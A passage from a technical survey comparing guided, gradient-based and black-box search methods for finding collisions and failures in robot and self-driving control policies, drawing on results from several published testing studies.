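3. Draw many random starting situations (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), run the policy only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeat with new draws until the policy fails.

The predictor takes very little time compared with a rollout, so the search can discard thousands of easy situations almost for free. Uesato and colleagues tested five separately trained policies in each simulator. These are the results for the median case:

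| | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. Training the humanoid policy took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than that for a 95% chance of finding at least one fall, so a developer could run as many episodes in testing as in training and still see no falls.

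Selecting the worst candidate from a larger pool helped further. With ten times as many candidates, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 5 to 3 for driving and from 33 to 11 for the humanoid. With a tenth of the original number, it rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues describe the ideal case as

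probability of failure = g(x) · h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of the starting situation x and h(θ) is how prone version θ is to failing. If a stronger version fails a thousand times less often everywhere, the ranking of situations stays the same, and the search uses only the ranking. But suppose that early versions crash in sharp bends, and the final version has mastered those and crashes only on a rare sequence of gentle ones. The predictor will then send the search to the sharp bends, where it finds nothing.

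The researchers also tried a simpler method, which reran the final policy on the exact situations in which training runs had failed. For the humanoid, this method needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, 11 times fewer than random testing, but for one of the five policies none of the old situations caused a fall. The predictor still worked for that policy, so the general pattern of difficulty had carried over from training even though the individual failures had not.

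Failures seem to carry over less well between systems with different designs. Wang and colleagues tested one self-driving system, P3, on scenes that their search had made for P3 and for three other systems. P3's plans led to a collision in 32.0% of the scenes made for P3, in 14.0% and 13.1% of those made for two other planners, and in 6.8% of those made for the weakest system, which is below the 8.5% for unaltered scenes. An earlier version of the same policy is much more similar to the final one than these systems are to P3, but the result suggests that an arbitrary weak policy may be a poor stand-in.

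An outside tester may also be unable to get the training records. The method doesn't need the policy's weights, but a company that keeps its weights secret will probably keep its training records secret too.

A guided search does not directly measure the failure rate, because it tests difficult situations more often than the robot would encounter them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure. If the search picks a kind of situation ten times as often as it normally occurs, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. Estimating the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. The correction fails if the predictor assigns almost no probability to situations that do cause failures, since the search will then almost never test them.

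### Adaptive stress testing

Many collisions depend on how a run starts and on what happens during it, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a sensor reading being wrong for half a second. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable sequence of such disturbances that ends in a failure. Probability matters because almost any robot will crash if enough goes wrong at once.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the objective as follows. Let x(t) be the disturbance at step t and s(t) the state of the simulator. The search has to maximise

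p(x(0) | s(0)) · p(x(1) | s(1)) · … · p(x(T−1) | s(T−1))

over all sequences for which the final state s(T) is a failure. A learner chooses the disturbances, trained by reinforcement learning like the policies themselves. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. At the end, it receives a fixed bonus if there was a failure. If there was none, it loses an amount equal to the *miss distance*, the smallest gap between the vehicles. The miss distance is again a graded score, and it leads the learner towards its first failure.

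Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A collision that requires two disturbances, each with a probability of one in ten, gets a reward of 2 × ln 0.1, or −4.6. A collision that requires a single disturbance with a probability of one in a thousand gets −6.9, so training favors the collision with two disturbances.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only compiled software with a hidden internal state, so they could not set that state directly. Instead, their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point and then try a different continuation.

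Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. In 18 encounters, the search found a near collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then below the other one. For the other 82 encounters, nobody knows whether a near collision was impossible or the search missed it. Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time.

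*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors, and it found collisions in all three scenes. The pedestrian was to blame in two of them, including one where the pedestrian nearly stopped and then turned into the car. The third exposed a real fault, since the car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The search did not favor this collision because the objective counted all collisions alike. To get only useful failures, a tester has to define a failure as a collision that the vehicle could and should have avoided.

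Koren and colleagues compared two learners, a neural network and the tree search that Lee and colleagues had used. They report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their figures support this in only two of the three scenes. They also multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that factor, the tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision, while the network took 0.8 million, 0.8 million and 1 million to settle on a path. The tree search needed far fewer steps in the second scene, which revealed the car's fault. However, the collisions the network found were more probable in all three scenes.

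### AdvSim's comparison of search methods

Wang and colleagues compared five black-box methods on the same self-driving system. Each query simulated the lidar data for a changed scene and ran the whole system once to get a five-second plan.

| Method | Queries per scene | Scenes with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 0 | 8.5% |
| Bayesian optimisation | 75 | 28.5% |
| Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients from queries | 100 | 14.6% |
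| SimBA, which tries fixed steps one at a time | 100 | 14.7% |
| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic algorithm (evolutionary search) | 1,600 | 23.3% |

Bayesian optimisation caused the most collisions with the fewest queries. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the search having few variables and to the score changing in jumps, which makes estimated gradients unreliable. The query budgets differ by a factor of more than 20, so the table doesn't show how the other methods rank. For example, the genetic algorithm may have beaten NES only because it had four times as many queries.

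The table also has no row for independent random draws. The paper calls SimBA "random search", but SimBA adds or subtracts one fixed change after another and builds on earlier results, so it is a guided method too. The number of scenes that would have produced a collision after 75 random changes is therefore unknown.

### Searching over fog instead of pixels

A policy that steers by camera has too many inputs for any of these methods to change one by one. *AdvNav* (Li and Jiang, 2026) reduces the problem to a few parameters that control the shape of a pattern of smooth light and dark patches. The same pattern is laid over every camera image and looks like haze or dust on the lens. The paper tests policies that follow written directions through a building, such as "go down the stairs and stop by the table".

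In each round, the evolutionary search tries ten patterns, runs the policy along the whole route with each, and uses the best two as parents for the next ten. It also adds the best pattern to the disturbance built up so far, or reverses the direction of the change if no pattern helps. The search can run for up to 20 rounds but averaged under seven, at about 32 seconds per round.

Since most routes either succeed or fail outright, Li and Jiang use two graded scores. The trajectory score measures how much further from the goal the robot stops and how much less direct its path becomes. The action score adds up, over all steps, the probability of the most likely wrong move minus the probability of the right one. It can therefore rise while the robot is still on course. They measured what each contributed:

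| Guidance | Routes that failed because of the disturbance |
| --- | --- |
| None (random search) | 23.4% |
| Trajectory score only | 30.9% |
| Action score only | 45.7% |
| Both scores | 47.9% |

The action score accounted for most of the difference. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 94 routes, in which case the results for the action score alone and for both scores together would differ by two routes.

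Li and Jiang also searched for patterns with other methods. Bayesian optimisation made 19.1% of routes fail and SimBA 20.2%, both below the 23.4% for random search. The first two percentages fit a sample of 89 routes but the third does not, so random search was probably tested on a different sample. With so few routes, a difference of a few percentage points also means little. Still, Bayesian optimisation did best in AdvSim and worst here, so its success in one set-up is a poor guide to how it will do in another.

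The search made HAMT, an older policy, fail on 49.7% of the routes in the full test set that it otherwise completed. A policy built on the GPT-4V model failed on 87.3% of a smaller set. These figures count routes on which the robot did not reach its goal and do not measure collisions. A robot that stops in thick fog counts as a failure, although stopping may be the safest choice.

### Whether a policy's own scores can guide the search

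AdvNav's results suggest that action scores are an excellent guide, but evidence on actual collisions suggests otherwise. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) studied six policies that also follow written directions, in simulated buildings where robots can hit obstacles. Reaching the goal was weak evidence of safe driving. When the simulator let robots slide along obstacles, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact.

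Pham and colleagues then looked for signals that predict a collision within the next three movements. The signals from the policy were how evenly its scores were spread, the gap between the best two scores, and the probability of stopping. The signals from outside the policy were the free space ahead, measured with a depth camera, and a record of places where the robot had already got stuck. The outside signals predicted collisions better. They also built a guard that uses only the outside signals to block risky forward moves. In simulations where obstacles brought the robot to a complete stop, the guard cut the number of colliding steps by 62% to 98% for five policies.

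A likely reason is that a small gap between two scores shows that the policy rates two options almost equally, which doesn't mean a collision is likely. The gap can be small when both options are safe doorways, and large when the policy is about to drive straight into a glass door. A search for small gaps would therefore concentrate on the doorways and miss the glass door.

AdvNav avoids this because its action score uses the known correct route, so it measures how close the policy is to choosing a move already labelled as wrong. The TurtleBot's collision rules work the same way. FORWARD is wrong wherever they apply, so its lead in the policy's scores shows exactly how close the policy is to breaking the rule. A search over single decisions can therefore rely on those scores. A search for collisions over whole runs has no such label for each step and should use distances from the simulator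 instead. Pham and colleagues tested policies that use cameras and language, so the scores of a small lidar policy may predict collisions better or worse than those policies' scores did.

### Guided and random testing at equal budget

Sceptics object that guided testers often do no better than random ones with the same budget. This is almost inevitable when faults are common. If a policy breaks the rule on 15% of the admissible set, the ten random inputs that start an evolutionary search have an 80% chance of including a violation, so the search usually ends before any guidance begins. If the rate is one in 10,000, that chance is 0.1%, and finding a violation depends almost entirely on the guidance. A comparison on an easily broken policy is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would compare on a reliable one.

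Counting failures can also make a guided search look better than it is. Once it has found one failure, it can produce hundreds more by slightly changing the input, and all of them may come from the same fault. Random draws are spread over the whole admissible set, so 20 random failures may reveal more separate faults than 500 guided ones. A fair comparison has to count different kinds of failure, or the number of queries needed to find the first one.

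MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang introduced in 2022, tests a policy by changing the starting situations of earlier runs. It keeps a changed situation if the policy earned less reward there, or if the run passed through states unlike those seen before. In the original experiments, the preference for unfamiliar states helped it find more failures. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the program and tested it on the four original tasks and three new ones. In most cases, MDPFuzz found more failures with that preference switched off. The simpler version still favours situations with low reward, so the result counts only against guiding the search towards unfamiliar states. It shows that a plausible form of guidance can use up computing time and make the search worse.

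The evidence for guided search is strongest where failures are rare. When Lee and colleagues gave each method equal computing time, random simulation found no failures. The guided search used by Uesato and colleagues was 27 and 61 times as fast as random testing, even including the time to train its predictor. Both searches had good information to guide them, a miss distance in the first study and a large record of related failures in the second. A tester who doubts the quality of a guide can spend half the budget on random draws. If the guide is useless, the search then takes about twice as long as random testing alone, and the random draws can still be used to bound the violation rate.

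## Gradient-based search compared with black-box search

A gradient-based search computes each new input from the slopes of the network's scores at the current input. Like the guided searches above, it needs a graded score.

### The sign-gradient update

Let m(x) be FORWARD's lead at input x, so a violation means m(x) > 0. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published for image classifiers in 2014, moves every input by the same amount ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative:

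x′ = x + ε · sign(∇m(x)).

The repeated version takes smaller steps of size α and computes the slopes again after each one:

x(k+1) = Π[x(k) + α · sign(∇m(x(k)))].

Π is the projection back into the admissible set. For a box, it moves any value outside its interval to the nearer endpoint. This version is commonly called the basic iterative method (BIM) or projected gradient descent (PGD).

A network with two neurons is enough to show two steps. Its inputs are again the distance d to an obstacle ahead, from 0.135 to 0.185, and the distance g to the goal, from 0.2 to 1. The neurons and the lead are

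A = max(0, 4d + 2g − 1), B = max(0, 8d + g − 2), m = A − B − 1.1.

The search starts at the centre of the box with a step size of 0.1.

| | d | g | A | B | Lead m | Slope for d | Slope for g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.160 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0 | −0.26 | 4 | 2 |
| After step 1 | 0.185 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −4 | 1 |
| After step 2 | 0.135 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 | 2 |

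At the start B is off, so both slopes come from A and are positive. Step 1 raises d to 0.26, which is outside its interval, so the projection brings it back to 0.185. B is now on and reverses the slope for d. Step 2 therefore lowers d to 0.085, and the projection moves it up to 0.135. FORWARD now leads by 0.04, so the policy drives toward an obstacle 13.5 centimetres away.

A single step of 0.2 from the same start would have ended at d = 0.185, g = 0.8, where the lead is −0.04. It misses the violation because it relies on slopes that are wrong once B turns on.

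### What slopes cost with and without the weights

The backward pass through a network takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass, so each step with the weights costs about as much as two queries. Nudging each of d inputs in turn takes d + 1. Over a search of 40 steps, the difference is large only for a policy with many inputs:

| Inputs | With the weights | With the scores only |
| --- | --- | --- |
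| 9 | about 80 queries' worth | 400 queries |
| 3,600 | about 80 queries' worth | 144,040 queries |

For the TurtleBot policy, 400 queries take less than a millisecond. The estimated slopes are also exact apart from rounding, as long as no neuron switches on or off during the nudge. Anyone who can see this policy's scores can therefore run nearly the same gradient search as someone who has its weights.

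A nudge that switches a neuron on or off gives the wrong slope. In the example, changing d by 0.03 in each direction from its starting value turns B on at one end, and the measured slope is 2 instead of 4. Any nudge smaller than 0.015 gives the correct slope.

Camera images make the cost of nudging a real obstacle. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a policy that steers a car from images in the TORCS driving simulator. Nudging each pixel up and down takes two queries per pixel, or 14,112 for an image of 84 by 84 pixels. To reduce this, they used the fact that pixels with steep slopes tend to lie next to each other:

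1. Pick some pixels at random and estimate their slopes.
2. Keep the pixels whose slopes exceed a threshold θ.
3. Estimate the slopes of their neighbours, and repeat from step 2.

Ten rounds took about 1,230 queries per image and 100 rounds about 5,900. The resulting changes to the images reduced the policy's reward about as much as those from the full estimate. Xiao and colleagues also bound the total error of the estimated gradient. If the search finds all S pixels with slopes of at least θ, the error is at most

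S · C · δ² + (d − S) · θ,

where δ is the size of the nudge and C depends on how sharply the scores bend. The first term is the error in the slopes it estimates, and the second covers the slopes it treats as zero. The bound assumes smooth scores, so it fails where a nudge switches a neuron.

The paper suggests that its black-box method can run faster than a search using backward passes. Its own classification of the attacks contradicts this, since it lists the one-step gradient attack as fast enough for real time and the per-image estimates as too slow. One version of the method saves time by estimating a single change from the first frames of a drive and applying it to every later frame. This did nearly as much damage as the same procedure with exact gradients, while a random change applied the same way had little effect.

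### Estimates from random directions

A tester can also nudge all the inputs at once in a random direction u, measure how fast the score changes, and multiply u by that rate. The average of these products over many directions is the gradient.

At the start of the example, the true slopes are 4 for d and 2 for g. Raising both inputs gives a rate of 6, so the estimate is (6, 6). Raising d while lowering g gives a rate of 2, so the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (4, 2), which matches the true slopes, although the second estimate alone has the wrong sign for g.

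Even a rough gradient estimate from random directions can be useful. With 3,600 inputs, a step based on 100 random directions gains about a sixth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, and it takes 101 queries instead of the 3,601 needed to nudge each input separately. An accurate estimate takes at least as many queries as nudging each input, because if all the slopes are about the same size, the error in each one is as large as the slope itself until the number of directions approaches the number of inputs.

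Adding random noise to the input can also produce a slope where the exact derivative is zero. Suppose a tester sees only the TurtleBot's actions and records 1 for FORWARD and 0 for a turn. The derivative of that record is zero almost everywhere, but the share of noisy inputs that give FORWARD changes smoothly as the centre of the noise moves, so the search can follow the slope of that share. If all the noisy inputs give a turn, the estimated slope is zero and the tester is back to random sampling.

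The same method works on whole rollouts but takes much more computation. *Flipping the Coins* (2026) uses it as a baseline for simulators with hard on-off switches, such as a power grid simulator. For each random disturbance, the baseline subtracts the loss of an undisturbed run from the loss of the disturbed run and multiplies the difference by a term computed from the disturbance. It then combines the result with a second estimate of the gradient. With S samples for each estimate, one update takes 2S + 1 rollouts. If S = 50 and each rollout has 512 steps, one update takes 51,712 policy queries, plus the simulation.

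Estimating gradients is not always the best use of queries. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. Methods that estimate gradients did better at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier. When the size of the change was fixed in advance, methods that don't use gradients tended to do better, especially under a separate limit for each pixel. Searching a box of admissible sensor readings is more like the second task, because the box also limits each input separately, but a navigation policy with nine inputs is a very different network from an image classifier.

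### Why gradients help more when there are many inputs

Suppose the lead changes linearly, every slope has size s, and each of the d inputs may move by at most ε. The sign-gradient step moves every input in the helpful direction and raises the lead by ε · s · d. If the search chooses each direction at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change in the lead is ε · s · √d. The gradient step therefore changes the lead √d times as much, which is 3 times for nine inputs and 60 times for 3,600.

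With nine inputs, repeated random attempts can match the gradient step. Each input can be raised or lowered, which gives 512 patterns, so a thousand random attempts have an 86% chance of including the best one. With 3,600 inputs, even the best of a million random patterns gains only about a twelfth as much as the gradient step.

The advantage of gradients depends on how many numbers the search varies, which can be far fewer than the policy receives. For example, a search over the position of a simulated wall varies only two numbers, so random attempts work well. Gradients also have no advantage when the search varies many inputs but only two of them affect the score.

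### The test on 780 TurtleBot policies

Amir and colleagues compared a gradient search with verification, which covers all the values in a range at once. They used both to check each of their 780 TurtleBot policies against the three collision rules, or 2,340 cases. Verification settled every case and found violations in 2,126 of them. Of the 780 policies, 752 broke at least one rule: all 260 trained with DDQN, 256 trained with Reinforce and 236 trained with PPO.

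The gradient search used BIM with 40 steps of size 0.01, starting from the centre of each box. For both methods, an input counted as a violation only if FORWARD led by the margin set for the policy's training algorithm.

| Training algorithm | Violations found by verification | Found by gradient search | Share found | No violation found by gradient search | Of these, actually in violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
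| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% | 375 | 360 |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% | 109 | 90 |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% | 435 | 255 |
| All | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% | 919 | 705 |

The last two columns follow from the published counts and matter most to someone choosing a policy. When the gradient search found no violation, one existed in 77% of cases, and in 96% of cases for DDQN policies. A tester who treated an unsuccessful search as a pass would have approved hundreds of faulty cases.

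The search was weak, though, because it used a single starting point and could not reach the whole box. If the slopes at that point led to a harmless peak, it could not restart elsewhere. Forty steps of 0.01 move an input by at most 0.4. The goal angle runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a full turn, and starts at 0.5, so the search never tried angles below 0.1 or above 0.9. This excludes a 72-degree sector of goal directions. The six clear beams and the goal distance start at 0.6 and can only just reach the ends of their intervals, and only if all 40 steps go the same way, while the short beam can cross its whole interval in five steps. Making the step size proportional to the width of each interval and adding a few dozen random starting points would have removed these problems with little extra computation.

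The required margin may also explain some of the misses, because a search counted as a failure if it ended at an input where FORWARD led by less than the margin.

The comparison also didn't include random sampling, so although its result favours verification over one particular gradient search, it doesn't establish whether black-box sampling would have done better or worse than gradients. A tester could draw about 80 random inputs with the same computation as 40 gradient steps, which would give at least a 95% chance of finding a violation if the violation rate is 3.7% or more. A million draws per case would give the same chance at rates down to three in a million, and all 2,340 cases would take about 39 minutes at a million queries a second.

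Amir and colleagues describe gradient methods as extremely scalable, but this advantage is only useful for networks that are too large to verify. On a policy this small, verification usually checked a collision rule within seconds, so a tester has little reason to settle for a gradient search that misses some collisions.

### Checking the candidates matters as much as the direction

An older paper, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), compared gradients with random sampling by changing the observations of policies for two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in mountain car, it drives an underpowered car up a hill. Both policies learned with DDQN, so the score each gives an action estimates how much reward that action will lead to.

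They tried four attacks:

| Attack | Direction of the change | Size of the change | Choice of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling along the gradient | the gradient, computed once | several random sizes | the worst action found |
| Naive sampling | random | random | the worst action found |
| Gradient descent | the gradient, computed again at each step | a fixed number of steps | the last input reached |
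| One-step sign attack (Huang and colleagues) | the sign of each slope | fixed | the only input computed |

Sampling along the gradient reduced the reward most, followed by naive sampling and then the two plain gradient attacks. Both sampling attacks pick the worst action by comparing the actions' estimated rewards in the robot's true situation. Naive sampling needs only these estimates, so it is a black-box method.

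Pattanaik and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the attacks' different objectives. The attack of Huang and colleagues lowers the probability of the best action, which may make a harmless second choice more likely. The gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues raises the probability of the worst action. However, cart-pole has only two actions, so lowering the probability of one is the same as raising the probability of the other. The different objectives therefore can't explain the ranking on that task.

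A better explanation is that the two leading attacks test several candidates and keep the worst, while the other two accept their final input. A fixed step can skip over a narrow region of bad actions. The single step of 0.2 in the earlier example failed for a similar reason. A gradient search can check every input along the way with almost no extra computation, because the forward pass has already computed the scores.

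The tasks are also small, with four inputs for cart-pole and two for mountain car, so random attempts should do well on them. Of the two attacks that check their candidates, the gradient-based one still did better.

### Random noise and random search in recent tests

Recent tests on robots seem to contradict this result, because random changes did almost no damage. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated four-legged robot whose policy receives 34 numbers. Every attack could change each number by up to 0.125. The counts below are total falls over ten runs on each of three kinds of ground.

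| Attack | Falls in 30 runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 |
| Random noise | 1 |
| One sign-gradient step (FGSM) | 2 |
| Repeated steps (PGD) | 6 |
| Best two of the other gradient attacks | 8 each |
| Gradient attack steered by a trained network | 10 |

The random attack here adds noise without checking its effect on the policy. A random search would try many noise patterns at each step, compare the policy's outputs and keep the worst pattern, as naive sampling does. The table shows that random noise seldom makes this robot fall, but it doesn't compare gradient-based search with black-box search.

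Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary gradient attacks change the next action as much as possible but ignore what follows. A robot can often recover from one bad step. Their attack trains a network on the reward over the whole run to decide which inputs to change most. The difference between ten falls and eight is too small to confirm that this helps, although the attack also reduced the robot's average reward and speed the most on all three kinds of ground.

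In a test on a physical robot, the choice of score seemed to matter more than the use of gradients. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes attacks on a small wheeled robot that drives 300-step stretches of an indoor track. Its policy receives 130 numbers, of which 128 are a compressed camera image. One attack followed the gradient of a critic, a second network that predicts how far the robot will break its limits, and drove the robot off the track in 3 of 10 runs. The critic's predictions hardly changed within the permitted range, and following their gradient mostly slowed the robot down. An attack that used the policy's own gradients forced the robot off the track in 9 of 9 runs, half the time within about 35 steps. Random noise of the same size did not force it off the track in any of 9 runs.

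Leaving the track is at least a physical failure, but many studies measure only lost reward, which can occur without a collision. *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective* (2025), for example, compares attacks on three simulated navigation tasks by the average reward the policy earns under attack.

### Where slopes vanish or mislead

A gradient search that starts outside the spike from the grid search cannot find it, because the slope is zero everywhere outside the spike. The centre of the goal-distance range, 0.6, is exactly at the spike's edge, where common software also assigns zero slope to a neuron that is just about to turn on. A search that starts at the centre, as that of Amir and colleagues does, would therefore never move.

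Converting scores into probabilities can also shrink the slope that a gradient-based search follows. The attack of Huang and colleagues uses the logarithm of the best action's probability, whose slope shrinks as that probability approaches 1. When the higher of two scores exceeds the other by about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the slope to zero, although the scores still have usable slopes. Searching on the difference between the scores avoids this problem.

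With discrete actions, such as the TurtleBot's turns and steps, a small change to the input can leave the result of a rollout unchanged even if it changes the network's scores. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) includes a test case with discrete dynamics for this reason, and predicts that gradient guidance will be ineffective on it because the score surface is flat. An evolutionary search gets no guidance from a flat score either, but it can make large jumps, whereas a gradient search stays where it is.

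Long rollouts bring a different problem, because the slopes of all the steps multiply. Over 80 steps, a small deviation grows about 2,000 times if each step enlarges it by 10%, and shrinks to about a five-thousandth of its size if each step reduces it by 10%. A huge slope is accurate only for tiny changes to the input, so a normal-sized update leads to a result the slope did not predict.

### Direct comparisons in simulated driving and robotics

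*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of these problems for self-driving cars. It changes the steering and acceleration of other vehicles at each of 80 time steps until the tested car collides with one of them. The search has 160 variables for one vehicle and 640 for four. Its main score is the average distance between the tested car and the nearest other vehicle, with penalties when the other vehicles leave the road or hit each other.

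Moving another vehicle changes its distance from the tested car directly, and indirectly because the tested car sees the vehicle and reacts. KING computes only the direct effect, using a simple formula for how vehicles move. It runs every simulation with the driving policy but without differentiating the policy. KING can therefore be used by a tester who lacks the policy's weights but controls the other vehicles and can compute how they move.

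In the comparison, each method had 180 seconds of computing time for each of 240 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. A collision counted only if the other vehicles stayed on the road and did not hit each other.

| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Seconds per round | Seconds to reach 50%, one vehicle | Seconds to reach 50%, four vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KING | 82.5% | 1.90 | 9.98 | 6.40 |
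| Gradients of both effects | 75.8% | 3.27 | 19.33 | 14.67 |
| CMA-ES (evolutionary search) | 68.3% | 1.40 | 9.34 | 9.39 |
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 | 9.25 | 15.22 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 1.73 | 11.88 | 22.12 |
| SimBA | 64.2% | 1.38 | 14.14 | 19.68 |
| Bandit-TD (estimated gradients) | 29.6% | 4.43 | never | never |

KING, which uses gradients, found collisions in 198 scenarios, and the best black-box method found them in 164. With one vehicle, random search and CMA-ES were slightly faster than KING at finding collisions in half of the scenarios, so gradients did not help where collisions were easy to find. With four vehicles, KING was the fastest to reach half, as one would expect with more variables.

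CMA-ES beat random search by only four scenarios out of 240, so the guided black-box methods gained almost nothing from their guidance. Bandit-TD, which estimates gradients by finite differences, did far worse than random search. Estimating gradients in hundreds of dimensions took so long that the method completed only about 40 rounds in 180 seconds.

Computing both the direct and indirect effects gives a more accurate gradient, but the search then found fewer collisions than KING. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to each round taking longer, which left time for only about 55 rounds instead of 95. They suspect that the indirect effect matters more for policies that are harder to fool, because these react better to the other vehicles.

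KING also tests TransFuser, a policy that uses camera and lidar data from the CARLA simulator, which cannot supply derivatives for either. With four vehicles, KING caused a collision in at least 80% of scenarios. In about 20% of scenarios, a rule-based expert driver could not avoid the collision, so those scenarios don't reveal a fault in the policy.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, isolated the effect of gradients more cleanly by using two versions of one algorithm. RADIUM looks for many different failures and retrains the policy on them as it goes. One version proposes each new scene at random near the last one. The other also shifts the proposal along the gradient,

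x′ = x + ε · ∇log p(x) + noise,

where p(x) is higher for scenes that are both likely and harmful. Both then accept or reject the proposal by comparing p at the old and new scenes. If the gradient is zero, the versions are identical.

On three problems without cameras, such as steering groups of drones through wind, the gradient methods led to policies with lower failure rates than the gradient-free ones. These problems had 20 to 1,280 search variables. On problems with cameras, plain gradient search did no better than a black-box method. Dawson and colleagues suggest that objects hiding one another make the gradients unreliable, since a tiny movement can make an object appear or disappear in the image. The gradient version of RADIUM still did better on some of these tasks, because it can reject a large step in a bad direction. The camera problems also had at most 30 variables, so gradient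 search had less of an advantage.

These results measure how safe the policies were after retraining, which is only indirect evidence of how well each search found failures. The comparison also gave each method the same number of samples instead of the same time. Computing gradients made a rollout take 1.1 to 2.4 times as long on the problems without cameras, about 2.5 to 3 times as long for the cars, and more than 4.5 times as long for the drone with a camera. Gradients at best halved the number of rounds, and a saving of that size would not have made up for the slower rollouts on the drone problem. Suya and colleagues argue for judging attacks by running time, after finding that the usual practice of allowing equal numbers of rounds undervalues fast methods.

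According to the theory behind RADIUM, gradients are certain to help if the cost is smooth enough. The number of steps then grows at most roughly with the square of the number of variables, while the number of points in a grid grows exponentially. Dawson and colleagues point out that this smoothness condition fails when rigid objects touch, as they do in a collision.

### Restarts, copies and mixed searches

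Gradients save compute on a single decision only if enough starting points lead to a fault. Let v be the violation rate and b the share of starting points from which the gradient search reaches a violation. On average, random sampling needs 1/v queries and the gradient search needs 1/b runs. If a run takes as much compute as 80 queries, the gradient search uses less compute than sampling only when b is more than 80 times v. Since b can't exceed 1, sampling uses less compute whenever the violation rate is above 1.25%.

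For rarer faults, whether gradient search beats random draws depends on the shape of the score. In the evolutionary example, the score rises towards the diamond-shaped fault from everywhere. Starting from the centre, a gradient search with steps of 0.01 reaches the fault in nine steps, the equivalent of about 20 queries, while random draws take 200 on average. In the spike example, only an eighth of the range has any slope, so gradient search needs 23 random starts for a 95% chance of success. Each start takes the equivalent of at least two queries, so the search saves nothing over 47 random draws.

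A tester without the weights can also train a copy of the policy and compute gradients on the copy, with mixed results. According to *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the one-step gradient attack works fairly well with the real weights, but changes computed on a substitute often fail on the target because they fit the substitute's decisions too closely. In the driving tests of Xiao and colleagues, training a copy to imitate the target's answers and estimating the target's gradients from queries both worked better than using a policy trained separately for the same task.

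A poor copy does less harm when the search uses it only to choose which inputs to try. Suya and colleagues describe attacks that start from inputs found with a copy and then query the real model. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* follows the gradient of a learned stand-in for the score, runs each proposed input in the real simulator, and uses the outcome to correct the stand-in. Such searches report only failures observed in the actual system, so errors in the copy or stand-in can waste queries but cannot produce false alarms.

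## When an unsafe action becomes a collision

An unsafe action in response to an input leads to a collision only if the robot can get into a situation that produces that input and what it does there ends in contact.

The invented policy that outputs FORWARD whenever d + 0.5g is above 0.6 has faults that would never show up in some buildings. The collision rule applies only when the distance d to the obstacle is at most 0.185, so the policy breaks it only if the distance g to the goal is more than 0.83. If no obstacle in a building is more than 0.6 metres from the goal, then g is at most d + 0.6, which is at most 0.785 whenever the rule applies. The robot therefore turns away every time in that building, even though the policy breaks the rule on 15% of the admissible set.

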